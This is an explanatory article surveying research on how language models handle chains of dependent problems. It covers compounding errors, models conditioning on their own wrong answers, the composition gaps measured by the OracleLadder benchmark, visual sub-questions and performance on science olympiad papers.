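If GPT-4o solved each problem independently with 97.1% accuracy, it would get all ten right 75% of the time (0.971^10). It solved 50% of the forward chains and hardly any of the backward ones. A backward chain of ten leaves nine conditions unresolved until the last problem, and the model then has to work back to the first. Only o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did better on backward chains than forward ones at the longest lengths. This may be because it can write out its working in any order and so start with the last problem, but Miner and colleagues leave the cause open.

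Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forward scores drop sharply with the first link and then barely change up to five problems, which doesn't look like accumulated errors. If every link lowered accuracy as much as the first, the model would solve fewer than 1% of the five-problem chains. A misunderstanding of the format, or trouble extracting the model's answers, would fit the pattern better. Miner and colleagues raise the possibility of overfitting to GSM8K, but the wrong answers they examined by hand all came from GPT-4o and o1-preview. Many of those came from misreading the text. For example, a model would read "If it is true there are 17 ripe oranges", assume that there were 17, and change its working to match.

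A numerical mistake affects later steps less in these chains than in Compositional GSM. A model that calculates Jackson's age as 3 still concludes that he isn't 5, and gets the right number of dogs. The chain should still count as wrong, because the marking program checks for every intermediate answer. The correct branch also always restores the original GSM8K problem, so a model that has memorized the answer can get that step right without working out whether the condition is true.

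### Longer chains and reasoning models

*R-Horizon* (2025) tests reasoning models on chains of problems from harder sources, including the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). In each problem after the first, one number is replaced by the previous answer plus or minus a constant. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links GSM8K problems in a similar way for small models. The table's baseline for a chain of n problems is p^n, where p is the model's accuracy on single problems.

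| Model | Problems | Single problems | Chain length | Baseline | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GSM8K | 82.8% | 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, trained on chains of up to five | GSM8K | 86.0% | 2 | 73.9% | 58.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, reasoning | MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 58.9% | 11.8% |
| The same, trained on chains of four | MATH500 | 94.6% | 8 | 64.1% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 50.7% | 24.6% |
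| Qwen3-235B Thinking, reasoning | AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, reasoning | AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67.0% | 29.2% |

Motwani and colleagues explain the shortfall with an extra factor for each step, σ, which represents keeping track of earlier results and using them correctly. The chance of being right up to step j is then the chance of being right up to the previous step, multiplied by p × σ_j. For the original Qwen-2.5-3B, σ_2 is 35.1 / 68.5, or 0.51, so after solving the first problem, the model was about half as likely to solve the second as it would have been if given the second problem alone.

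This factor responds to training only if the training problems are chained. Further training on single problems raised R1-Qwen-7B's single-problem score from 93.6% to 95.6%, but its score on chains of eight fell from 11.8% to 8.4%. Training on chains of four raised the score on chains of eight to 50.6%, not far below the baseline. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for repeated insertions into data structures, where training on chains improved performance on both chains and single insertions, but training on single insertions helped only marginally with chains.

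Qwen3-235B Thinking nearly reached the baseline on problems from 2024 but scored less than half of it on problems from 2025, even though its single-problem scores for the two years were almost equal. *R-Horizon* attributes the steeper drops to harder problems. It also reports that each model tends to go wrong once its reasoning reaches a certain length, about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens for R1-Qwen-7B and 8,000 to 10,000 for a 32-billion-parameter version. Models also used too many tokens on early problems and often stopped before the last one. Calculating the linking number was a minor source of error.

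Memorization could also explain the difference between the two years. The constant in each link restores the number in the original problem, so a model that saw the problem in training can answer it even after getting the previous one wrong. R1-Qwen models sometimes got the final answer right after an earlier mistake, and *R-Horizon* suggests contaminated training data as the reason. The 2024 problems had been public for longer, so models would be more likely to have seen them in training.

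Stronger models have since replaced all the models in the table, so the percentages don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

### A model's own wrong answers

Sinha and colleagues use a much simpler task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time without writing out any steps. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake. The first turn is easier, though, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number.

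To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers to control how many were wrong. They scored each turn separately, so that one early error did not make every later turn count as wrong. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, apparently because the context was longer. Each increase in the share of wrong answers lowered their accuracy further. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but wrong answers in the history lowered their accuracy too.

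Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from next-token training, since another wrong total is a plausible continuation of a list full of them. The effect violates the independence assumption, but it can't explain why models finish fewer error-free chains than the baseline, because those chains contain no mistakes that could cause others. That shortfall must come from steps that become harder even when all the earlier steps are right, as with the second problem in Compositional GSM.

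Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, makes a model less likely to imitate its context. The software also removes the working from earlier turns, and the models' new working did not refer to their earlier answers. They seem to have recalculated each total from the words and numbers, which were all still in the context.

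Other remedies worked less well. Models without this training still got worse as errors accumulated, even when they reasoned step by step. Telling Gemma 3 to recheck earlier totals helped at first, but the extra text filled its context sooner. Removing older turns from the context helped more, though this only suits tasks where only the latest total matters.

Reasoning also let models do much longer sums in one reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the baseline, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps. Without written working, large non-reasoning models could add no more than six numbers.

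### Wrong solutions that reasoning models read

A wrong total on its own gives the model no reasoning to follow. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a complete but incorrect solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. The incorrect solutions came from three of the open models. The table covers 10 AIME problems from 2024 and 13 from 2025, chosen because those three models solved them only some of the time. Each model made 16 attempts per problem.

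| Model | 2024, no draft | 2024, one wrong draft | 2025, no draft | 2025, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 51.9% | 18.8% |

Qwen3-32B lost more than 20 points, although Qwen3 reasoning models had ignored wrong totals in the running-sum task. This is probably because a model can ignore its earlier totals and add up the numbers again, whereas a flawed solution to a hard problem contains a plausible method, and the model may not have a better one.

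Cheng and colleagues found direct evidence of such borrowing in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. After reading a wrong attempt, the models produced solutions more similar to it than those they produced without seeing it.

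Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tests. When the models identified the error themselves, two Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. GPT-OSS-20B also got steadily worse when it revised its own answers over several rounds, though taking the most common answer from independent attempts improved its score.

Whether a model repeats a mistake can depend more on seeing the mistake's exact wording than on any warning about it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents built on small language models became more likely to repeat a command after seeing it fail. Error messages that quoted the failed command made a repeat roughly twice as likely as messages that didn't, while rewriting the rest of the message had almost no effect.

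### Errors that fade

In a conversation, an error can disappear without anyone correcting it. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots with a written memory that the system updates after each turn. The researchers created 144 conversations of 15 turns each and, at turn 3, inserted one false statement about something like a user's plan or preference. They compared the results with those from otherwise matching conversations in which the statement was true.

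In conversations where an error had entered the memory, Qwen2.5-7B's replies one turn later contained that error 58.4 percentage points more often than in the error-free version. After twelve turns, the difference fell to 4.0 points. For OLMo3-7B, it fell from 64.2 to 6.7 points. The figures cover 125 such conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 120 for OLMo3-7B.

The error often stopped appearing in ordinary replies because the conversation had moved on. It lasted longer in the memory, and a direct question could still bring it out. In another type of memory, which stores each exchange separately and never rewrites it, the false entry stayed throughout.

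Xiao and colleagues also tried to undo the effect of an error on Qwen2.5-7B three turns after the error occurred. Correcting only the conversation history reduced the remaining effect on direct questions by 27.5%, correcting only the memory reduced it by 70.2%, and correcting both reduced it by 98.3%. If only the conversation was corrected, the model could still use a false note in its memory.

### When errors compound, stay constant or get corrected

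These results are compatible with those from arithmetic because a wrong value affects later steps only if they use it. A conversation can continue without relying on an earlier false statement, but the locker problem can't be solved without the number of unicorns. Dependent subparts in an exam resemble the locker problem, except that a real exam may also let the candidate start again from the figure.

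Errors compound in a stronger sense when one mistake makes new mistakes more likely. This effect appeared in non-reasoning models that saw their own wrong totals and in several open reasoning models that read a flawed solution. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were much less affected. The error rate stays roughly constant only if the model can ignore earlier mistakes and the steps don't become harder as the chain grows. Training on chains helps keep later steps from becoming harder, which is why it brought R1-Qwen-7B close to the baseline.

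To correct an error, a model needs a second way to reach the answer and has to use it. The energy check in the velocity-time question is one example, though it can't catch a misread graph. Models may also fail to look back at all. For more than half of the problems in *R-Horizon*'s chains, models didn't reconsider any earlier problem.

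## Problems where every intermediate answer is supplied

When a model fails a chain of linked problems, it may have got a step wrong, or it may have got every step right and then failed to use the results. Supplying the answers to the steps can show which happened. In September 2026, *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* introduced OracleLadder, a test of this kind. Six models often failed mathematics problems even when given a list of the steps and the answer to each. However, when the researchers checked their work, they found that many of the lists were incomplete and that faulty marking had caused some of the failures.

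### How OracleLadder works

GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each problem and a reference solution, then writes a roadmap, a short list of intermediate goals called milestones. Each milestone has an answer that a program can check. The researchers withhold the final step because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. In the velocity-time question from the first section, the milestones could be the distance and the force, and the full problem would ask for the work.

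The model under test first attempts each milestone separately. It then attempts the full problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus the correct answers to all the milestones. It gets eight attempts at each milestone and at each level of help, and one right answer in eight counts as solving it. Combining the two sets of results gives five gaps:

| Full problem | Model solves every milestone alone | Model fails at least one milestone |
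|---|---|---|
| Solved without help | No gap | No gap |
| Solved with the roadmap | Roadmap gap | Missing-milestone gap |
| Solved only with the roadmap and answers | Milestone-execution gap | Missing-milestone gap |
| Never solved | Composition gap | Capability gap |

A roadmap gap suggests trouble with planning, since the model can do the steps once it knows what they are. A milestone-execution gap suggests that the model can do a step alone but not as part of the longer problem. In a missing-milestone gap, the model can't do a step but succeeds with help, while in a capability gap it fails even with help.

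This definition of the composition gap is stricter than the one in the chart experiment because the model must also fail when given the correct intermediate values.

### Results for 354 problems and six models

The researchers started with 2,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and GPT-5.4 produced usable roadmaps for 1,024 of them. From these, they kept the problems that had at least two milestones and that Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, failed in all eight attempts even though it solved each milestone at least once. This left 354 problems.

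The researchers tested this model, two versions they had trained further, and three other open models. They trained one version, OutcomeRL-2K, with rewards for correct final answers, and the other, MilestoneRL-2K, with rewards for milestones as well. The last column leaves out problems that GPT-5.5 flagged as likely grading or format errors.

| Model | Solved without help | Roadmap gap | Milestone-execution gap | Missing-milestone gap | Capability gap | Composition gap | Composition gap after removals |
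|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base (April 2025) | 76 | 42 | 23 | 11 | 31 | 171 (48.3%) | 36.7% |
| OutcomeRL-2K | 106 | 44 | 9 | 11 | 29 | 155 (43.8%) | 32.5% |
| MilestoneRL-2K | 96 | 40 | 19 | 10 | 22 | 167 (47.2%) | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | 161 | 33 | 14 | 6 | 22 | 118 (33.3%) | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 52 | 38 | 21 | 15 | 57 | 171 (48.3%) | 37.0% |
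| DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) | 143 | 25 | 6 | 9 | 46 | 125 (35.3%) | 25.4% |

The composition gap was the largest of the five for every model. But the researchers had chosen problems that one model failed even though it solved their parts, which made a large composition gap likely, at least for Qwen3-8B-Base and the two models derived from it. The percentages don't measure how common the gap is in ordinary problems. All six models are also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

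Rewarding milestones did not shrink the gap more than rewarding final answers alone. The gap was 4 problems smaller than Qwen3-8B-Base's for MilestoneRL-2K and 16 smaller for OutcomeRL-2K. This fits the earlier finding that practice on single steps does little to help models with chains of steps, but the comparison is weak because MilestoneRL-2K trained on half as many attempts and the two training runs differed in other ways.

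The length limit on replies also affected the results. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.1 failed 213 of the 354 problems at every level of help. With the limit of 16,384 tokens used for the table, it failed 171. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 179 to 140. Some of the failures under the lower limit therefore occurred because the model ran out of tokens.

### Wrong roadmaps and wrong answers

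The researchers used three controls to test whether a roadmap helps simply by making the model work more methodically. In the first, they gave models a roadmap from a different problem. In the second, they gave general advice to break the problem into steps, solve each one and combine the results. In the third, they kept the right roadmap but attached milestone answers from other problems. The table shows how many of the 354 problems each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

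| Model | No help | Wrong roadmap | General advice | Right roadmap | Right roadmap, wrong answers | Right roadmap, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76 | 56 | 72 | 107 | 103 | 121 |
| OutcomeRL-2K | 106 | 107 | 108 | 135 | 122 | 133 |
| MilestoneRL-2K | 96 | 78 | 96 | 123 | 119 | 140 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 161 | 163 | 164 | 183 | 187 | 194 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 48 | 60 | 94 | 73 | 100 |
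| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 143 | 140 | 152 | 169 | 160 | 163 |

Each model solved 22 to 42 more problems with the right roadmap than with no help. Wrong roadmaps and general advice made little difference or lowered the score, so the roadmap's content matters, and telling a model to work in steps is not enough.

The answers added much less. DeepSeek-V3.1 and OutcomeRL-2K solved slightly fewer problems with the right answers than with the roadmap alone. For these two models and gpt-oss-20b, right answers were not reliably better than wrong ones. The researchers suggest that stronger models can recover from a wrong answer if they have enough room to reason. Answers from unrelated problems may also be easy to disregard because they look out of place. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, where the wrong material was a plausible solution to the same problem, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell sharply.

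A model that works out the steps again instead of using the answers it was given may fail the full problem because it is unreliable at the steps, rather than because it has trouble combining them. Suppose it solves each of two milestones in 30% of attempts. If it tries each milestone separately eight times, it has an 89% chance of solving each at least once, and so of passing the milestone test. But by the product formula for linked problems, it gets both right in the same attempt only 9% of the time, so it has a 47% chance of never doing so in eight attempts.

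### Incomplete roadmaps and faulty marking

To find out why models failed, two of the researchers examined 100 problems that MilestoneRL-2K had not solved at any level of help. They judged that 50 of the roadmaps left out a necessary step, so a solver given every intermediate answer would still have had to work out that step. Another 26 problems had a faulty or ambiguous reference answer, five were too hard for the model, and one had a milestone that made no sense on its own. Only 18 were composition failures, in which the milestones were sufficient but the model failed to combine them.

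The two raters initially agreed on 67 of the 100 problems. They settled the rest with a fixed rule that favoured faults in the data over composition failure. If the sample is representative, composition failure accounts for 18% of the 189 problems that MilestoneRL-2K never solved, which is about 34 problems, or a tenth of the full set. This share is far below the 36.4% in the results table because the automated review removed only suspected grading and format errors and kept problems with incomplete roadmaps.

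The automated review was also poor at identifying grading errors. On the problems that both reviews covered, GPT-5.5 flagged only 6 of the 20 that the human raters had attributed to faulty reference answers. Agreement between the two reviews was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.14, so the range of 24% to 37% is a rough estimate.

One problem whose roadmap is incomplete shows how hard it is to write a good roadmap. In this problem, Josef travels 60 km in an hour and a half, first by train at 50 km/h and then by bicycle. The distance he cycles in kilometres and his cycling speed in km/h are both natural numbers. The task is to find how long he cycles.

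- Let v be the distance he cycles and r his cycling speed. The total time gives (60 − v)/50 + v/r = 3/2.
- Rearranging gives (50 − r)(v + 15) = 750.
- With part of the journey left for the train, the natural-number solutions (v, r) are (10, 20), (15, 25) and (35, 35).
- Dividing distance by speed gives three possible times: 30, 36 or 60 minutes.

MilestoneRL-2K never solved this problem with the original roadmap. The repaired roadmap had four steps like these, but its third step gave the pairs as (10, 20), (35, 15) and (60, 10). The last two don't satisfy the equation in the second step, and they would mean cycling for 140 minutes or six hours on a 90-minute journey. The fourth step gave the correct final answer. MilestoneRL-2K still got only two of eight attempts right with this roadmap in the prompt, perhaps because the pairs contradicted the final answer. The researchers did not count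 repairs like this as evidence, because they give away the answer.

### Inability or inconsistency

A model that fails all eight attempts at each of three levels of help may still be able to solve the problem. If it had a 5% chance of success on every attempt, it would fail all 24 about 29% of the time. In a rerun on the 18 composition failures, MilestoneRL-2K solved 11 at least once, six of them without any help.

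MilestoneRL-2K was inconsistent on other problems too. Without help, it solved 96 of the 354 problems at least once in eight attempts, but only 26 at least five times. Much of what looks like inability in a single attempt could be a low success rate.

The researchers later gave the same 18 problems, with roadmaps and answers, to gpt-oss-20b and to Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. They could no longer run MilestoneRL-2K, so they chose Qwen3-8B as another model of the same size and family. This time they marked the answers by hand. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 at least once, and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18.

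Qwen3-8B answered 14 of the 18 problems correctly in at least six of its eight attempts, so most of these successes were not luck. Hand marking made a difference because 14 of the 18 had an issue with the reference answer or the required format. One reference answer was 4884 instead of 49,894. Another question asked for a maximum and the points where it occurs. Qwen3-8B gave both correctly every time, but the program read only the last one and marked all eight attempts wrong.

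These results also cast some doubt on the MilestoneRL-2K reruns, which the program marked. If the program accepts one way of writing an answer and rejects another, a model can seem inconsistent when only its formatting has changed.

The best evidence for a real composition gap is a problem that asks for an area. Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it calculated the area as 5 or 65/4 every time. The correct area is 19/4, which gpt-oss-20b found in six of eight attempts. On a second problem, Qwen3-8B again solved both milestones every time but solved the full problem in only one of eight attempts, while gpt-oss-20b solved it in all eight.

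Even the area problem doesn't quite prove inability, because a model with a 25% chance of success would fail eight times in a row about 10% of the time. But unreliable steps or bad marking would hardly explain the result, so this model does seem to have had trouble combining correct intermediate answers.

In the only other problem that Qwen3-8B never solved, the supplied milestone answers were wrong. The roadmap treated x = 1 as a root of a parabola that passes through (1, −1), and this error carried into two later milestones. Qwen3-8B followed the supplied answers to a wrong result. gpt-oss-20b pointed out the contradiction in several attempts, and it reached the correct answer in seven of eight attempts by recalculating the volume.

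### What changes when the roadmap has more steps

The same failure can count as a composition gap or a capability gap, depending on how finely the problem is divided. The original roadmaps had about two milestones per problem, so much of the work could lie in steps they didn't list. Adding milestones gives a model more chances to fail one, and a single failed milestone rules out a composition gap.

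The researchers tested this by having another model, Inkling, write new roadmaps for 39 of the problems, averaging seven milestones each. gpt-oss-20b had shown a composition gap on 12 of the 39 with the original roadmaps. With Inkling's, 11 of those became capability gaps and one became a missing-milestone gap. The new milestones were also harder for gpt-oss-20b, which solved 53% of them alone, compared with 94% of the original ones. When it had to solve only half of the milestones, seven of the 12 remained composition gaps.

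The gap also nearly disappeared on other sets of problems. Qwen3-8B showed it on none of 35 problems from MATH500 and one of 38 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The model still failed many of these problems at every level of help, but it had nearly always failed a milestone too. These roadmaps also had more steps, averaging 4.7 milestones for MATH500 and 5.2 for AIME.

The benefit of the roadmap held up much better. On the AIME problems, Qwen3-8B solved 17 of 38 with the right roadmap, 5 with a wrong one and 2 with no help. A small programming test of ten problems gave a similar result. There, 6.5% of Qwen3-8B's attempts passed with no help, 41.2% with a plan, and 88.8% with a plan and working code for each part. With the code, the model solved every problem at least once, so there was no composition gap.

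### Sub-questions about an image

A model may need to work out what to look for in an image before it can answer a question about it. *V-REX* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 702 items with an average of 3.6 questions each, including the final one. For example, a model deciding who is mainly responsible for a road accident should first ask about the condition of the two vehicles, not how many vehicles are in the picture. Human annotators wrote the chains of useful sub-questions, and every question is multiple choice.

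In the Planning task, the model chooses the most useful sub-question from several options and then receives the correct answer to the one it chose. In the Following task, it receives the right sub-questions but has to answer them itself. The table shows accuracy on the final question.

| Model | Final question only | After Planning | After Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B Instruct | 44.6% | 32.9% | 54.0% |
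| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.1% | 57.9% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 77.1% | 75.6% |
| o3 | 79.0% | 84.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5 | 77.1% | 86.0% | 81.4% |

The stronger models benefited from both tasks. The two Qwen models did better when someone else chose the sub-questions but worse when they had to choose their own, even though they received correct answers to whatever they chose.

Fan and colleagues describe one visual composition failure, in which a model answered every sub-question about a book cover correctly but got the final question wrong. They do not report how often this happens, but the Planning results allow a rough estimate for GPT-5. Its accuracy was 86.0% overall and 84.3% on items where it had chosen at least one unhelpful sub-question. It usually chose well, so its accuracy on the remaining items can't have been much above 86%. GPT-5 therefore probably missed more than one in ten final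 questions after choosing every sub-question correctly and receiving all the answers. This miss rate is an upper limit on composition failures, because the final question may require another look at the image, which the model can misread.

Wrong answers to sub-questions reduced accuracy more than poor choices of sub-question did. In the Following task, GPT-5's accuracy on the final question was only 53.6% when it had answered at least one sub-question wrongly. Even a poorly chosen sub-question adds accurate information about the image to the model's input, but a wrong answer adds false information.

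Sub-questions can also lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise get right. In one puzzle, a model worked out the repeating cycle of animals and where the fourteenth fell in it, then chose an irrelevant sub-question about birds and answered with a bird instead of a frog. Another model correctly counted three fully visible cars without help but gave a wrong number after working through the annotators' sub-questions. The gains were smallest on items that mainly involved finding or counting things, where a better plan does little to help a model that can't see a detail.

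In one part of the test, models can also use shortcuts in the text instead of reading the image. GPT-5 correctly answered 77.6% of the questions about maps, traffic, screen layouts and trends without the image, compared with 85.7% with it. On the other types, it scored between 29% and 41% without the image.

### Sub-questions that the model poses itself

In ordinary use, nobody supplies the sub-questions. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, Amjith (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, to write its own, using reinforcement learning and no examples of good sub-questions. A reply earned a reward only if it contained at least one answered sub-question and a correct final answer. For comparison, Amjith trained the same model to answer directly, using the same questions and training settings.

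On 500 questions about photographs from the A-OKVQA test, the untrained model scored 46.8%, the directly trained one 51.6% and the self-questioning one 52.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The self-questioning model's extra 0.6 points amount to three questions, which could easily be chance.

Self-questioning reduced accuracy much more clearly on simple questions. CLEVR contains questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, and even the untrained model scored 97.4% on it. The self-questioning model trained on photographs scored 81.0%, but 97.6% when Amjith told it to answer directly. It could still interpret the scenes, so the loss came from writing the sub-questions. A version trained on CLEVR lost much less, scoring 97.2% with sub-questions and 98.6% without them.

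Amjith also compared the self-questioning model with the untrained one on each type of photograph question. Accuracy rose by 50% on counting and 33% on identifying materials, but fell by 37.5% on colour, 16.7% on activities and 13.3% on spatial relations. This fits the idea that sub-questions help when a question has several parts and hinder when it has only one. The evidence for the benefit is weak because the untrained model also lacked the reinforcement learning that accounted for most of the overall gain. Amjith does not give the number of questions of each type, and some types may have had very few in a sample of 500.

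Many of the model's sub-questions restated the problem instead of dividing it. For example, when given a question about what sport was being played, it might generate the sub-questions "What activity are the people doing?" and "What game is it?" In other cases, a sub-answer contained the correct answer to the main question, but the model's final answer used a different word, which the marking program did not accept.

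## Science olympiads: figures and dependent subparts in one paper

Science olympiads are competitions for the strongest school students, and their theory papers combine figures with long chains of subparts. The 2026 International Physics Olympiad, for example, had three problems with 23 subparts in total. Organisers publish marking schemes that give credit for intermediate steps, and contestants' scores show how many points a medal requires.

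### Physics olympiads and four types of problem

In *HiPhO*, released in September 2025, Yu and colleagues tested 30 models on 360 problems from 13 physics olympiad papers of 2024 and 2025. They left out experiments and questions that ask for a drawing, and sorted the rest into text-only problems and problems with the three types of figure described in the first section.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86% on text-only problems, 81% on problems with an illustration, 75% where the figure specified variables and 67% where it contained data. Grok-4 scored only 51% on problems with data figures. Yu and colleagues attribute these losses to trouble reading values from plots and interpreting features such as peaks. Weaker models fell much further behind when the problem required the figure. GPT-5 scored 75% on problems where the figure specified variables, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 29%.

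The steady decline suggests that figures make problems harder for models, but each group contains different problems, and those with data figures may be harder for other reasons. Models did worst in optics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55%. Optics problems combine ray diagrams with demanding derivations.

A model could reach the gold threshold without reading figures. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, did so on eight of the 13 papers, twice as many as Intern-S1, the best open vision-language model. On the 2024 international paper, DeepSeek-R1 scored 24.6, while GPT-5 scored 20.2 and narrowly missed gold. The thresholds allow this, since gold on the 2025 international paper took 19.7 points out of 30.

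Some subparts cannot be solved without the figure. *P1-VL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, where contestants must measure the radii of bubbles in a picture and estimate how fast the bubbles rise. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had the highest average scores on the 13 *HiPhO* exams. Luo and colleagues' open vision-language model, trained on physics problems, came third, with 12 gold medals and one silver.

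### Data analysis in the astronomy olympiad

The International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics has a separate data analysis exam, in which students read values from plots, process tables of measurements and draw graphs. Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad*, gave five models the theory and data analysis exams from 2022 to 2025. Two former contestants who had since led national teams marked the answers, deducting points only once for an error carried into later parts.

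| Model | Theory, 2022–2025 | Data analysis, 2022–2025 | Theory, 2025 | Data analysis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.2% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 75.7% | 81.2% | 70.0% |
| o3 | 77.5% | 67.7% | 73.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.7% | 54.8% | 69.8% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 47.9% | 60.2% | 30.0% |

Four of the five models scored about 10 to 13 points lower on data analysis than on theory. Students' median score averaged 39% on data analysis and 29% on theory, so the models' lower data analysis scores don't simply reflect harder exams.

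GPT-5 lost about 69 of the 600 data analysis points, more of them by misreading plots and images than through any other type of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 146, with misreadings and calculation errors tied as the main causes. The other three models lost the most points on drawing plots, which they had to do by writing code. Their low scores therefore reflect trouble producing figures as well as reading them.

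On one question, every model explained correctly that a hotter object's radiation curve is higher and peaks at a shorter wavelength, but none picked the graph that showed this. On another, the models had to measure distances in images of quasars using a scale bar. GPT-5 was mostly right, while the others were off by 20% to 50%. A third question required reading values from a plot of the universe's expansion as the first step in a longer calculation. Most models abandoned the plot for other methods, which were wrong.

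GPT-5's average in data analysis may overstate its ability. The 2025 exam was held in August, after the training cutoffs of all five models. Pinheiro and colleagues argue that exposure to the older exams had little effect, because scores in 2025 were close to the four-year average. This was true of theory scores, but every model scored below its average on data analysis in 2025, and GPT-5 fell from 94% over the previous three years to 72%. The students' median that year was 36%, only slightly below their average. Each exam has only two data analysis problems, so the drop could be chance, but exposure to the older exams could also explain it.

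The models also lost a significant number of points on theory problems with figures because they misread the figures. They lost more to conceptual mistakes and errors in geometry or spatial visualisation, which together accounted for 60% to 70% of the points lost. On a problem about a solar eclipse, for instance, three models assumed that the centres of the Sun, Moon and Earth lie on one line, which is generally untrue. The text described the geometry in full, so better vision would not have prevented the mistake.

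### How ScienceArena marks answers

*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest test of olympiad papers. It covers seven competitions in physics, five in chemistry and one in biology, and reports scores for fourteen models released between December 2025 and May 2026. The biology paper has fixed answers that a program can check. For the other papers, an AI judge reads the model's answer alongside the official solution and marking scheme, then awards partial credit for each subpart.

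To calibrate the judge, Zhao and colleagues had olympiad gold medallists mark answers from five older models on the 2025 international physics and chemistry papers. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judges, gave each model a total within one point of the medallists' on both papers.

Agreement on individual subparts was weaker. In physics, Gemini 3.5 Flash differed from the medallists by an average of 0.069 points per subpart. With 40 subparts per model, that adds up to almost 3 points out of 30, so some errors must have cancelled out in the totals. The researchers refined the judge using the medallists' explanations, so it may agree less well with experts on answers it was not tuned on.

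A Gemini judge could also favour Gemini models, which take the top three places overall. As a check, judges from several companies marked the same Gemini 3.5 Flash answers to the 2026 papers. The four judges that could see the original pages gave averages of 28.3 to 29.8 out of 30 in physics and 56.0 to 57.1 out of 60 in chemistry. Of these four, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave its own answers the highest mark in physics but the lowest in chemistry, so the results don't clearly show bias.

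Chemical structures are harder to mark. Of 50 answers that depended on them, the four judges gave at least half a point too much to 5, 8, 9 and 21.

### One complete solution or one subpart at a time

Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of presenting a problem. In the first, the model gets the whole problem and writes one complete solution. In the second, which they call interleaved solving, it gets one subpart at a time, with the earlier subparts and its own uncorrected answers still in the conversation. The table shows the score for the complete solution first, then the score for interleaved solving.

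| Model | International physics, 2025 (out of 30) | International chemistry, 2025 (60) | Chinese chemistry, 2025 (100) | Chinese physics, 2025 (320) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.84 → 25.67 | 45.52 → 48.43 | 52.87 → 57.12 | 234.1 → 271.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.19 → 27.30 | 42.02 → 46.45 | 50.94 → 57.44 | 242.4 → 302.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.80 → 25.63 | 33.52 → 33.98 | 39.48 → 46.59 | 285.6 → 289.5 |
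| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.90 → 22.73 | 31.15 → 41.68 | 36.45 → 49.61 | 251.0 → 273.0 |

Models scored higher when solving by subpart in all 16 comparisons. The average gain was about 9% of the available marks, but individual gains ranged from under 1% to almost 19%.

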